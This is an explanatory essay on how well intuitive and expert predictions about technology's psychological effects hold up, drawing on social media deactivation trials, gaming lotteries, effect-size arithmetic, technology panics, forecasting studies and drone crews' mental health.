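# How reliable are intuitive predictions about technology's psychological effects on users

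## What it takes to test a prediction about technology and the mind

People often predict how a new technology will affect the minds of its users. Commentators have expected screens to numb soldiers, violent games to harden children, the internet to crowd out friends, and automation to dull skills. They now expect AI companions, chatbots that people use for friendship or romance, to cure loneliness or deepen it. Most of these predictions are intuitive, meaning that they rest on plausibility, analogy or anecdote and are made before anyone has measured the effect. Psychologists and economists have since measured many of these effects, but judging the predictions against the results takes some care because a prediction can sound precise and still fit almost any result.

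The intuitive claim that killing through a screen feels like a video game could mean that the controls look alike, that operators feel less guilt, that they fire more readily, or that they sleep well afterwards. Reuters' *UN investigator calls for halt to CIA drone killings* (2010) reported that Philip Alston, then the United Nations' special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, warned of a "Playstation" mentality among drone operators. E-International Relations' *Drones and Video Games* quotes a passage in which Major Martin, a drone pilot, describes a strike as "almost like playing the computer game Civilization" but adds "except with real consequences" and recalls feeling stunned. Because the claim has several possible meanings, the passage can seem to support Alston even though the essay uses it to argue against the "Playstation" critique.

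### Making the claim specific

A prediction becomes testable once it names the users, the comparison, the outcome, the size of the effect and the time span. For drones, it might be that a year after their first strike, drone crews report less guilt than crews of piloted aircraft who have fired the same weapons, by at least a fifth of a standard deviation. (On a bell-shaped scale, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) Comparing those drone crews with drone crews who have only watched and never fired would test a different claim, which might well get the opposite answer.

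The largest experiment on quitting social media has all five parts. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, all American adults who spent at least 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 percent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the 2020 US election, and offered the rest $25 to stay off for only the first week. An index measured how much of the past four weeks people had felt happy, depressed or anxious. Quitting Facebook improved the index by 0.060 standard deviations, and quitting Instagram improved it by 0.041.

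A prediction can be judged on four points: whether the effect ran in the predicted direction, whether it was as large as the forecast implied, whether it fell on the people the forecaster had in mind, and whether it came about in the way the forecaster described. A forecaster can be right on some of these and wrong on others. Take the worry that Instagram makes young women unhappy by keeping them from seeing their friends. The experiment supports the predicted direction, though the effect was modest. Women aged 18 to 24 gained most from quitting, 0.111 standard deviations, more than double the estimate for any other group. But the proposed mechanism looks wrong, at least over five weeks. Phone-tracking data from about a quarter of participants showed that all the time people saved on Instagram went to other apps, so extra hours with friends cannot easily explain the gain.

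### What each kind of evidence can show

An anecdote such as Major Martin's shows that an experience is possible and suggests what to measure, but it cannot show how common the experience is or whether a pilot in a cockpit would have felt the same. Population trends are also inconclusive. Depression and anxiety among Americans began to worsen around 2010, as smartphones spread. In *Could a social media detox improve our well-being?*, Allcott and Gentzkow (2025) call the timing suspicious but not definitive, because many other things changed in those years too.

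Surveys can compare thousands of users with non-users, but people who take up a technology already differ from people who do not, a problem known as selection. For example, Egami, Rahman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 97,602 people for *Causal effect of video gaming on mental well-being in Japan 2020–2022*. In an ordinary analysis, even after adjusting for factors such as age and job, gaming was associated with slightly more psychological distress in two of five estimates. The distress may have come first, since people who are frustrated at work or keep late hours may turn to games for relief.

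The team could check this because the pandemic had made two consoles scarce and Japanese shops were allotting them by lottery. Among the 8,192 respondents who had entered, chance largely decided who got the right to buy. In this comparison the sign reversed, with winners of a Nintendo Switch lottery reporting 0.18 standard deviations less distress than losers, and winners of a PlayStation 5 lottery 0.08 less.

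A lottery of this kind is a natural experiment, an event outside the researchers' control that exposes some people and not others nearly at random. It was not fully random because households that entered more draws had more chances to win, so the team had to adjust for the number of entries. The pandemic setting may also have inflated the benefit, since players in lockdown had less exercise and company to give up.

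Following the same people over time removes part of the selection problem, because each person is compared with themselves. Van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects*, asked 479 Dutch adolescents every evening for 100 days how long they had spent on social media and how happy they had felt. They felt slightly worse on days when they used it more. Stable characteristics such as family income or temperament can't explain that pattern, but a bad day can, if teenagers scroll more when they are already miserable. Because they gave both answers on the same evening, it is unclear which came first. When Allcott and colleagues applied the usual non-experimental methods to their own data, comparing people with each other and then with themselves over time, the estimates missed the experimental result in unpredictable directions and sometimes had the wrong sign.

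A randomized trial deals with selection by letting chance decide who uses the technology, but it has other limits. Fewer than one percent of the people Meta invited to the deactivation study completed it, and those who did were willing to give up their accounts for money. They also quit alone while their friends stayed on. A natural experiment can sometimes show what happens when a whole community joins or leaves instead.

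Facebook opened to American colleges in stages between 2004 and 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) compared the change in students' mental health at colleges that had just gained access with the change over the same period at colleges where access had not changed. Subtracting one change from the other removes the effect of lasting differences between colleges and of any national trend. The method assumes that mental health would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both groups, which nobody can observe directly. The study estimated that access to Facebook, which did not yet have a news feed, increased poor mental health by 0.085 standard deviations.

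Random assignment guards against selection bias only when comparing the assigned groups. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Replika, a popular AI companion, or to play a game. Only one of its seven hypotheses compared the two groups. The other six concerned people within the chatbot group, such as whether those who most wanted company would come to see the chatbot as more human. Those six are about who is affected and how, and they are still open to selection bias because, for example, people's desire for company was not randomly assigned.

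### Deciding the analysis in advance

Even in a randomized experiment, a researcher can run twenty analyses and publish only the one that worked. *Study preregistration* describes how a leading journal published a series of studies by the psychologist Daryl Bem that appeared to show people sensing the future. Critics blamed habits such as choosing the hypothesis after seeing the results, and pointed out that much mainstream psychology used similar methods. The main remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and analysis plan before they see the data.

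In a stricter version, the Registered Report, the journal reviews a study and decides whether to publish it before the results exist. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared 71 of these with 152 ordinary psychology articles. The first hypothesis was supported in 96 percent of the ordinary articles and 44 percent of the Registered Reports. Selective publishing may not explain the whole gap, because researchers may save their riskier ideas for Registered Reports. Preregistration without this review has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* found that preregistered studies had larger samples, but neither fewer positive results nor smaller effects.

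The deactivation trial shows how an analysis plan can change the way a result is read. On its own, the Instagram effect had a p-value of 0.016, so a gap at least this large would turn up by chance about 1.6 percent of the time if quitting did nothing. But the plan listed 61 primary and secondary outcomes, most of them political, and with that many tests some will look impressive by luck. After adjustment for the number of tests, the figure was 0.14, above the team's own threshold. The finding about young women came from an analysis that the plan did not include, so another study needs to confirm it.

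### The arithmetic of effect sizes

Researchers mostly report size in one of two ways. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The correlation *r* runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two things go together. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains how to move between them. With two large groups of equal size the conversion reduces to

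*d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²)

If using some technology has a correlation of 0.1 with distress, use accounts for 1 percent (0.1²) of the variance in distress. The formula gives *d* = 0.2 / √0.99, or about 0.2. If distress follows a bell curve in each group, the gap between a randomly chosen user and a randomly chosen non-user has a mean of 0.2 standard deviations and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because both people vary. The chance that the user is the more distressed of the two is the share of a bell curve lying below 0.2 / 1.41 = 0.14 standard deviations above its mean, which is 56 percent. With no effect, it would be 50 percent. Lakens finds this figure, the "common language effect size", easier to grasp than *d* or *r*.

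| *r* | Variance accounted for | *d* | Chance that a random user scores higher than a random non-user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25% | 0.10 | 53% |
| 0.10 | 1% | 0.20 | 56% |
| 0.20 | 4% | 0.41 | 61% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 0.63 | 67% |

Critics of a finding often point out that it explains only one percent of the variance, because that sounds like nothing. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, argue that squaring a correlation to get this figure is misleading. In their example, a player tosses a nickel and a dime and keeps whichever land heads. The nickel correlates 0.447 with the payoff and the dime 0.894, which matches the dime's being worth twice as much. Squaring the correlations makes the dime seem to matter four times as much. They prefer to compare effects with familiar benchmarks, such as the effect of antihistamines on a runny nose and sneezing,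 which is about *r* = 0.11.

Funder and Ozer also argue that small effects can add up. A baseball player's skill correlates only about 0.056 with the result of a single turn at bat, yet over some 550 turns a season it separates good teams from bad ones. Daily phone use looks like a similar case. But people also get used to things, and Funder and Ozer admit that some effects level off or reverse. Primbs (2022), replying to a similar defence of small effects by other psychologists, warns that the argument could be used to call any small effect important. It makes sense to measure whether the effect grows. Braghieri and colleagues did, and found that the harm increased with exposure over periods of up to two and a half years.

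Detecting small effects also requires large samples. According to Funder and Ozer, 400 people are not quite enough to distinguish a correlation of 0.1 from zero, and a correlation of 0.05 requires 1,500. The Replika trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). In a simple comparison of two equal groups totaling 183 people, the margin of error is about 0.29 standard deviations either way, though repeated measurements would narrow it somewhat. The trial therefore makes a large average effect unlikely but does not rule out one of 0.2 standard deviations.

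### Small on average, large for a few

An average shift of 0.2 standard deviations can occur because everyone shifts by that amount, or because one person in ten shifts by two standard deviations and the other nine do not change. In an example that Funder and Ozer repeat from the statistician Andrew Gelman, a teaching method that raises grades by a tenth of a point on average might raise them by a whole point for a tenth of the students.

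Daily diaries give some idea of how much social media's effects vary between people. In van der Wal and colleagues' study, the average effect on happiness was −0.08 on a standardized scale, but the effect was negative for 64 percent of the adolescents, positive for 11 percent, and too close to zero to count for 24 percent. These shares depend on the cut-off, which the team had set at 0.05, and on the study. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020) questioned adolescents six times a day for a week and found that 46 percent felt better after passive use and only 10 percent felt worse. Adolescents reported their feelings in the moment in that study and over whole days in van der Wal's, and the platforms had changed in between. The effect can also change for the same person. *Changing or stable?* compared two three-week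 periods six months apart, with a lockdown in between, and found that the effect had shifted for about half to two-thirds of the adolescents.

"Small on average but terrible for some" is therefore a prediction that needs its own evidence. The spread of scores can provide some. If a technology shifts everyone's score by 0.2 standard deviations, users' scores vary as much as non-users' do. If it shifts a random tenth of users by two standard deviations, the standard deviation among users rises from 1 to about 1.17, which a large trial could detect. A harm that strikes one user in many thousands would not show up this way, because a trial of ordinary size will probably not include anyone who suffers it.

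## How people arrive at these predictions, and how experts score when they write them down

People often predict what a technology will do to its users by first imagining one person using it. They guess how that person will feel, assume everyone else will react the same way, connect the reaction to a problem already in the news, and seldom expect to suffer it themselves. Psychologists have studied these steps separately, and most of the errors they have found lead people to overestimate the effect. Researchers have also started asking experts to write down their forecasts before the results come in, so that anyone can score them.

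### Picturing the user

Psychologists call predicting one's future feelings affective forecasting. Wilson and Gilbert (2005), in *Affective Forecasting*, report that people can usually tell whether an event will be pleasant or unpleasant, but overestimate how intense and lasting their feelings will be, an error called the impact bias. In one of their examples, students expected that being randomly assigned to a good or bad dormitory would make a large difference to their happiness a year later. By then, students in the desirable and undesirable buildings were almost equally happy.

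One cause is focalism, the habit of thinking about an event and forgetting everything else that will be going on at the time. Football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win tend to leave out work deadlines and car repairs. Their forecasts become more moderate if researchers first ask them to think about those other things. Someone imagining a childhood with a smartphone is in much the same position, because they think about the phone and forget the rest of the child's life.

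People also recover from bad news faster than they expect, partly because they find ways to explain it away. In another experiment that Wilson and Gilbert describe, participants received unflattering feedback about their personalities. They were less upset when it came from a computer than when it came from a clinician, perhaps because they could tell themselves that computers make mistakes, but they had not foreseen this difference.

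Predictions about technology are mostly about other people, which makes them harder. According to Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2022), people who judge how happy a blind person is tend to ask how they would feel themselves, and they imagine going blind rather than living with blindness for years. The same review describes a study of patients on dialysis, a treatment that filters the blood when the kidneys fail. On a scale from −2 to +2, patients rated their mood at 0.7 and healthy people rated theirs at 0.8, but the healthy people had guessed that patients would be at −0.4. Similarly, a forecaster who pictures a teenager's first week with a chatbot may learn little about its effects in the third year.

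People predict their feelings more accurately for ordinary days. In *Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life*, Moeck, Grewal and colleagues (2026) asked 209 adults to predict each evening how they would feel the next day, then prompted them nine times a day to report how they felt. They overestimated their good feelings by only two or three points on a 100-point scale. Their forecasts of bad feelings averaged about 30 points, close to what they remembered at the end of the day (29) but above what they had reported during the day (24). People have long practice at predicting ordinary days but none with a device that came out last month, so forecasts about new technology probably resemble the dormitory case more than this one.

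The little evidence on social media fits that guess and suggests that people can even get the direction of an effect wrong. The psychologists Christina Sagioglou and Tobias Greitemeyer found that people expected to feel better after using Facebook but felt worse, according to Pacific Standard's *Enjoy Life More*. *Affective Forecasting Errors in the Context of Social Networking Site Use* (Baum and Baumann, 2021) describes two studies of Instagram in which people overestimated both the pleasant and the unpleasant feelings it would bring. Those who forecast more pleasure also spent more time on it.

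### From one user to everyone

Technological determinism helps people turn a prediction about one imagined user into a prediction about society. It is the belief that a society's technologies shape every part of its life and that new ones are the main cause of social change. In *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, Orben (2020) argues that this belief governs most first reactions to new technology, and cites a study in which 53 percent of policymakers agreed that technology is an autonomous force that nobody can stop.

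Determinism can lead to optimistic predictions as easily as alarmed ones. Some early commentators expected the internet to educate children and reduce social inequality, while others expected it to expose children to violence and exploitation. Both groups assumed it would affect children in general in much the same way. The diary studies in the previous section give a reason to doubt this, since social media use was associated with worse moods in some adolescents and better moods in others.

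The forecaster then picks a current social trend as the technology's visible consequence. In the mid-twentieth century, Americans linked television to youth violence, and many now link social media to teenage depression. The argument is hard to refute because the technology and the problem did rise together. Orben adds that doubters regularly hear that the true effects will only become clear with time, a claim that no existing evidence can disprove.

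Forecasters who blame smartphones for the whole trend in a generation's mental health also assume, perhaps without saying so, that phones have a large effect on the average teenager. In the deactivation experiment, quitting Facebook made only a small difference on average. A six-week trial with adults cannot show what ten years of phone use does to a teenager, but anyone who attributes the whole trend to phones needs to explain why the measured effects are so much smaller than that explanation requires.

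### Leaving oneself out

In *The Third-Person Effect in Communication*, W. Phillips Davison (1983) proposed that people generally expect a persuasive message in the mass media to influence others more than it influences them. Monck's *The Third Person Effect* quotes one of Davison's examples, from two American surveys in 1945. Nearly four in five respondents said that the mass killing of Jews in Europe had not changed their attitudes toward Jews in the United States. Yet in one of the surveys, more than half expected other people's attitudes to change.

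Davison noted that the surveys fit two explanations equally well. People may overestimate the media's power over others, or they may underestimate its power over themselves. The gap between their answers about themselves and about others shows that at least one answer is wrong, but finding out which would require measuring how much people actually change. Davison also pointed out that people act on what they think a message will do to others, so this belief can have consequences even if the message has no effect.

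Orben quotes an observation that the critics, journalists and researchers who warn about a medium are "interestingly immune" to it. The people they worry about tend to be children, women or immigrants. Age may explain part of this. Protzko and Schooler (2023), in *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous*, gave 1,500 American adults a list of 24 technologies and social changes and asked which were contributing to the decline of today's youth. Seventy-three percent chose social media, 31 percent television, 5 percent radio and 2 percent novels. Respondents were 56 percent more likely to blame an item if they had not grown up with it.

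Each person answered questions about all 24 items, so this result does not simply reflect older people being more pessimistic. The gap shrinks from about nine percentage points to four once the analysis accounts for people's general tendency to regard some items as worse than others. The survey also told respondents that children appear to be in decline, so the percentages probably overstate how many people would have raised these worries unprompted. Education did not remove the gap, which was about eleven points among the 63 respondents with doctorates.

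### The cycle of technology panics

Orben uses the term "technology panic" for a period of intense public worry about a technology, and argues that such panics repeat in four stages. Her main example is radio. Americans owned 6,000 radios in 1922 and 44 million in 1940. In 1941 the pediatrician Mary Preston published a study of hundreds of children aged 6 to 16 and concluded that more than half were severely addicted to crime dramas on radio and film. She compared their consumption of these dramas to an alcoholic's drinking. The heaviest consumers were more nervous and fearful than the others, and they ate and slept worse.

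Preston's comparison has the same selection problem as today's surveys of gamers. Nervous children who sleep badly may well spend more evenings listening to the radio, and the association doesn't rule this out.

In the first stage of the cycle, worry spreads, as it did with radio. By 1936 about nine in ten New York households had a radio, and their children listened for one to three hours a day. A New York Times piece asked whether so much listening would make children ill, and the director of the Child Study Association of America warned that no lock could keep radio out of the home. In the second stage, politicians take up the worry and ask scientists for an answer. Scientists had only a small part in the radio debate, as Orben acknowledges, so television is a better example of this stage. A US task force reviewed the research and named television violence as a major contributor to violence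 in American society, although important earlier studies had found that television did not make children more aggressive.

Scientists then start almost from nothing, which Orben calls reinventing the wheel. They first ask whether the technology harms children, later which children and which content, and eventually whether troubled children seek it out. In 1933 researchers had asked how the effects of films varied with age and sex, and in the year Preston published, another researcher asked whether radio's effects varied with age. Without a theory that carries over from one medium to the next, research on one technology helps little with the next. In the last stage, a newer technology arrives before researchers have answered their questions. The alarm over radio faded without anyone settling whether Preston was right, and the same questions came up again about comics, television, video games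 and social media.

Orben supports this easily recognized cycle with selected examples. Nobody has counted the technologies that spread without a panic, so we cannot use the cycle to estimate how likely the next technology is to cause alarm.

### Writing, novels and comic books

The complaints go back much further than radio. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates recounts a warning that writing will make learners forgetful because they will rely on external marks instead of their memories. This is an unusually good prediction because it specifies a mechanism and a measurable outcome. People now make nearly the same argument about search engines and chatbots, and a later section covers how well it has held up.

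Eighteenth-century critics of the novel warned of reading addiction and "reading mania", which they associated with risk-taking and immorality. Protzko and Schooler point out that adults in this century complain that young people do not read enough.

In 1954 the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham published a book arguing that the constant stimulation and temptation of comic books contributed to many children's maladjustment. The sociologist C. Wright Mills praised it in the New York Times, and according to Orben it was instrumental in bringing about restrictive legislation. Adolescent aggression remained a serious problem afterwards. Carol Tilley criticized Wertham's research methods in 2012, but his argument has a problem even if every case in the book was accurate. A psychiatrist sees mostly troubled children, and if most children read comics, then most troubled children will too, whatever effect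 comics have on them.

### Why a panic can still be right

This history does not show that worries about new technologies are generally false. Protzko and Schooler explicitly make no claim about whether any technology on their list does harm. They explain why people worry, and people can worry for a bad reason about something harmful. Familiarity could also lead a generation to overlook a harm it grew up with.

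The fading of a worry is also weak evidence that it was mistaken. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) describes "privacy panic cycles" around technologies from early portable cameras to drones, in which alarm subsided as people got used to the device, and suggests that some current concerns about AI may fade too. But people may stop objecting to cameras because they have learned that cameras do little harm or because they have become used to having less privacy, and the drop in alarm doesn't show which.

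Lists of past panics are also a selected sample. Writers collect the ones that now seem funny, such as the alarm over novels, while warnings that proved correct tend to be remembered as discoveries. Judging by Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges, people who warned that it would make students unhappy seem to have had the direction right, but those who expected it to wreck a generation were predicting a much larger effect than the one measured. Both predictions can be called a panic, so the label doesn't show whether a forecast was accurate.

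### Forecasts of experiments

Experts have predicted well in at least one setting. In *Predicting Experimental Results* (2018), DellaVigna and Pope asked academic experts and nonexperts to forecast how 15 treatments would affect people's effort on a simple task. Some treatments changed the pay for each unit of work, and others used ideas from behavioral science. The average of the experts' forecasts came close to the actual results and was more accurate than 96 percent of the individual forecasts. Experts predicted the size of the effects more accurately than nonexperts did, but they were no better at ranking the treatments from best to worst. Experts with higher academic rank, more citations or more experience with this kind of experiment were not more accurate than other experts.

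Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the individual errors, but not an error that all the forecasters share. A forecast about technology in a newspaper or a parliamentary hearing is nearly always one person's, so it lacks even this partial correction.

Forecasters also share errors when they predict the results of experiments in everyday life. *A guide to megastudies* (Duckworth and Milkman, 2022) defines a megastudy as a very large field experiment that tests many treatments at once on one sample, using the same outcome. Katherine Milkman and her colleagues used one to compare more than fifty programs for getting members of a gym chain to exercise more (*Megastudies improve the impact of applied behavioural science*, 2021). They found that 45 percent of the programs significantly raised weekly visits, by between 9 and 27 percent, but only 8 percent had a measurable effect after the four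 weeks ended. Impartial judges, including behavioral science practitioners, public health academics and laypeople, failed to predict which programs would work best. Collins, in *What we learn when we test everything*, notes that they overestimated the gains and that their forecasts were unrelated to the results.

*Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) compared the forecasts of 90 practitioners from the gym study with very simple rules, including one that predicts no effect from any program. It did the same with forecasts from 24 professors and graduate students of how well 22 sets of text messages would persuade Walmart customers to get a flu vaccine. The simple rules did at least as well as the experts.

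Almost half of the gym programs worked, but the gains were so small that a forecast of zero could be more accurate than one that was far too high. If a program adds 0.1 visits a week, a forecast of 0.4 is off by 0.3, while a forecast of zero is off by 0.1.

Training sometimes helps. In *Politicizing mask-wearing*, forecasters predicted how well messages promoting masks during the pandemic would work on Democrats and Republicans. Academics and practitioners were more accurate than laypeople, and the forecasts correlated with the results, but every group overestimated the effects.

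Experts outside behavioral science show this kind of overconfidence too. In *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce*, cancer researchers estimated how likely it was that repeating five laboratory studies would produce the original results. None of the five repeats succeeded. The researchers' forecasts of whether the repeats would reach statistical significance had an average Brier score of 0.55. This score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower is better. Always answering 50 percent would have scored 0.25, much better than the experts. However, five studies is a small sample, and any optimistic forecaster would score badly when all five failed.

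### Forecasts of social change

Claims about what a technology will do to a generation are closer to forecasts of social trends than to forecasts of experiments. *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change* (Forecasting Collaborative, 2023) is the largest test of such trend forecasts. In the study, 86 teams of social scientists received more than three years of monthly American data on 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarization and racial bias. They then forecast each measure month by month for the year from May 2020. For comparison, the organizers collected forecasts from 802 members of the public who saw the same data, and ran three naive statistical models based on the historical average, a random walk from the last value, and a straight-line trend.

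The scientists were no more accurate than the public overall, although they did better on four measures, including life satisfaction and polarization. The scientists beat all three naive models on only one of 12 measures, people's stated associations between gender and careers. Six months later, 120 teams made forecasts using newer data and beat all three models on five measures, but their errors on polarization were about twice those of the straight-line model. Only one of the most accurate teams in the first round was among the winners of the second, which suggests that luck played a large part in winning.

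The pandemic had just disrupted many of these trends, so the test was hard. That may make it more relevant here, since people most want forecasts about a technology when it is changing how they live. The more accurate teams tended to have published on the subject, drawn on several disciplines, and used simple models with earlier data. Theory can also help. *Predicting how US public opinion on moral issues will change* reports a preregistered test on 60 survey questions in which a theory-based model had an average squared error of 29.7, against 32.7 for the benchmark. But extending past trends did exactly as well as the theory.

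Unlike those teams, some psychologists have had to improvise forecasts for reporters. *On the Accuracy, Media Representation, and Public Perception of Psychological Scientists' Judgments* (Hutcherson, Sharpinskyi and colleagues, 2023) covers 719 judgments about the pandemic's effects that 213 psychological scientists gave to the news media in spring 2020. The scientists mostly relied on intuition and analogy, and more than a quarter of the judgments fell outside their own area of expertise. People make the same kind of intuitive predictions about technology.

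That spring, the team asked 717 scientists and 394 laypeople whether depression, loneliness, charitable giving, violent crime and other things would rise or fall in the United States, then checked the answers against data gathered six months and a year later. On average, the scientists' judgments were no better than chance or the laypeople's. Those who considered themselves experts in an area were no more accurate about it.

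In the autumn the team asked new groups of scientists and laypeople how the same things had changed over the previous six months. The scientists again did no better than chance, although they had just lived through those months. Seeing a change firsthand does not seem to reveal even whether a national average rose or fell. This is a reason for caution about what teachers and parents often say in discussions of technology, that they have seen young people change. Hutcherson and colleagues also found that the public expects psychologists to predict social change better than politicians, laypeople and most other scientists do.

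### Language models as forecasters

*Can large language models help predict results from a complex behavioural science study?* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) tested chatbots' forecasts of an experiment in which 7,665 people rated the competence, warmth and four other qualities of men and women who did or did not show anger at work. The experiment measured 24 effects, which 119 researchers had already forecast. The researchers' average forecast had a correlation of 0.87 with the results. The average of 50 answers from a 2023 version of GPT-4 reached 0.89, compared with 0.07 for its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Far stronger models have appeared since, so these scores are weak evidence of what current systems can do.

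The correlations are high mainly because anger changes impressions of some of the six qualities much more than others. The researchers did worse on the question that had prompted the experiment. They expected people to penalize angry women in particular, but that bias did not reliably appear.

Lippert and colleagues also had 223 participants from a university pool make forecasts without help. Their individual forecasts were poor, but the averaged forecasts correlated with the true effects at 0.92 in one group and 0.84 in the other, about as well as the researchers' (0.87). The averaged student forecasts were less accurate about the size of effects, typically missing by around 0.4 standard deviations, compared with about 0.14 for the averaged researcher forecasts. Access to a GPT-4 chatbot then improved the students' forecasts slightly, but not significantly more than an ordinary internet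 search did. The researchers' averaged forecasts were among the most accurate in any of these studies, but still too imprecise to distinguish an effect of 0.06 standard deviations, like that of quitting Facebook, from no effect.

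## Distance and moral numbness in drone crews

Most research on drone crews concerns the Predator and the Reaper, armed aircraft that the US Air Force has flown over war zones from bases in the United States. A pilot controls the aircraft, a sensor operator aims the camera and helps guide the weapon with a laser, and an intelligence coordinator supplies information about the target. After a strike, the crew keep watching and may zoom in on a body to assess the damage, and they drive home when their shift ends.

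Some commentators expected the screen to make crews numb to killing, while others expected them to suffer more than airmen who fly into danger. *Airmen and Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* describes the two resulting stereotypes, "gung-ho joystick warriors" and heroes burdened with trauma.

### How distance could numb or traumatize

Alston's *Study on targeted killings* (2010) was mainly about the law, but his warning of a "PlayStation mentality" gave critics of drones a name for their fear that crews who watched death on a screen day after day would come to feel less concern and compassion.

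*Distance in War* (Campo, 2015) collects stronger versions of the claim. Lambèr Royakkers and Rinie van Est argued that "cubicle warriors" who had played video games through their teens would aim at blips on a screen without fully realizing that the blips were people. The social critic Laurie Calhoun wrote of training crews to kill "in the manner of sociopaths". The engineer Mary Cummings, a former Navy pilot, coined the term "moral buffer" for an interface that lets users feel less responsible for the harm they do through it.

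The idea that distance makes killing easier is older than drones. Dave Grossman, a former army officer, drew a curve on which resistance to killing weakens as the victim gets farther away. Campo discusses this curve in a dissertation on drone crews. Grossman relied heavily on S. L. A. Marshall, who claimed that most American riflemen in the Second World War never fired at the enemy. Later historians have doubted that Marshall collected the figures to support this.

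People who predict numbness reason that crews are physically far from the people they kill, that this distance makes those people seem less real, and that crews therefore lose some of their usual restraint and kill more often or with less hesitation. Psychologists call this loss of restraint moral disengagement, the switching off of one's usual moral standards, for instance by seeing victims as less than human. But physical distance doesn't necessarily produce emotional distance, because the camera shows a crew far more than most pilots see from a cockpit. As *Drones Risk and Moral Injury* points out, operators on the other side of the world immediately see the deaths they cause.

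The camera is also the basis for predicting trauma. In *Stress Disorders and Drone Pilots*, Kelly reports that the epidemiologist Jean Otto said drone pilots may stare at one piece of ground for days and "witness the carnage", whereas pilots of manned aircraft leave as soon as they can. An editorial in the Armed Forces Health Surveillance Center's *Medical Surveillance Monthly Report* (2013) adds that drone pilots work long, rotating shifts, miss the close bonds of a unit that deploys together, and fight a war during the workday and then go home to their families. Some press reports claimed that drone crews had more post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) than troops in the combat zone, a claim that an Air Force white paper dismissed as "sensational".

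### Diagnoses and symptoms

Otto and Bryant Webber used Air Force medical records from October 2003 to December 2011 to compare 709 drone pilots with 5,256 pilots who had deployed to Iraq or Afghanistan in manned aircraft. Each year doctors recorded 25.0 new mental health problems, including reasons for counseling, per 1,000 drone pilots and 15.9 per 1,000 pilots of manned aircraft. According to Kelly, Otto had expected drone pilots to have more problems because of the unusual pressures of their job.

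But the groups already differed. Twenty-seven percent of the drone pilots had an earlier mental health problem on record, against 16 percent of the others, and 48 percent had deployed at least three times, against 31 percent. Otto and Webber adjusted for both differences, age and length of service, which cut the ratio between the two rates from 1.6 to 1.1, with a margin of error from 0.9 to 1.5. Much of the raw difference therefore seems to come from who became a drone pilot, although the job could still raise the rate by as much as half.

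The comparison provides little evidence about PTSD in particular, because only three drone pilots were diagnosed with it. It also can't isolate the effect of drone work, because most of the drone pilots had previously deployed in manned aircraft and only 82 had never deployed.

Air Force records that run to June 2019 cover more people and make the excess among drone pilots look more real. They include 2,687 drone pilots and 13,384 pilots who had deployed in manned aircraft. After adjustment for age, sex, race and number of deployments, the drone pilots had 44 percent of the rate of mental health and behavioral problems found in the rest of the Air Force, and the other pilots had 31 percent. The drone pilots' rate was therefore about 1.4 times that of pilots in manned aircraft. Part of that gap may be an artifact, because the analysis counted anyone who had ever been a drone pilot as one for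 their whole career, including any diagnosis from before they flew drones.

Pilots of both kinds may look healthier than they are. A mental health diagnosis grounds an Air Force pilot, often for six months to a year, so pilots have a reason not to report problems. They also go through strict psychological screening before they start. The sensor operators and intelligence coordinators who work beside them did less well. The 6,793 in the same records had about the same overall rate of problems as other airmen but 32 percent more PTSD diagnoses.

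Anonymous surveys give crews less reason to hide symptoms. *Symptoms of Psychological Distress and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* (Chappelle, McDonald and colleagues, 2014) reports two surveys of Predator and Reaper crews. In 2010, 5 percent of 670 respondents scored at high risk of PTSD, compared with 2 percent of noncombatant airmen on the same bases. In 2012, 1.57 percent of 1,094 respondents did. Campo cites a 2014 Air Force study that found moderate to extreme symptoms in 4.3 percent of operators. The highest estimate, about 6.2 percent, comes from *Combat and operational risk factors for post-traumatic stress disorder symptom criteria* (2019), which covered only the 715 crew members who had witnessed at least one traumatic event as it happened.

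These estimates depend on the scoring rule and on who answers, and more than half of the crews did not answer the surveys in 2010 or 2012. But every estimate is well below the 12 to 17 percent of soldiers who reported high levels of PTSD symptoms after returning from Iraq or Afghanistan. Drone crews report more symptoms than airmen who do not fight but fewer than soldiers who do, so whether they count as traumatized depends on the comparison.

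The US Army flies its drones lower and closer to the units they support, so an operator may know the soldiers on the screen. Nelson, Wilson and Kurina (2022), in *Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder Among U.S. Army Drone Operators*, expected this might make the work harder to bear. They followed 678,548 enlisted soldiers from 2012 to 2014, including 2,856 drone operators. After adjustment, the operators' hazard of a PTSD diagnosis (their chance of receiving one at any given time) was 34 percent lower than other soldiers'.

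The comparison group was the rest of the enlisted Army, including infantry, rather than other aircrew. The result is also hard to interpret because the analysis adjusted for whether soldiers had taken a PTSD questionnaire and how high they had scored. The 34 percent gap is therefore partly between people with similar recorded symptoms, and it may reflect who gets diagnosed more than who is ill. Among the soldiers who took the questionnaire, operators scored 1.26 points lower on a scale from 17 to 85, a difference chance could easily produce.

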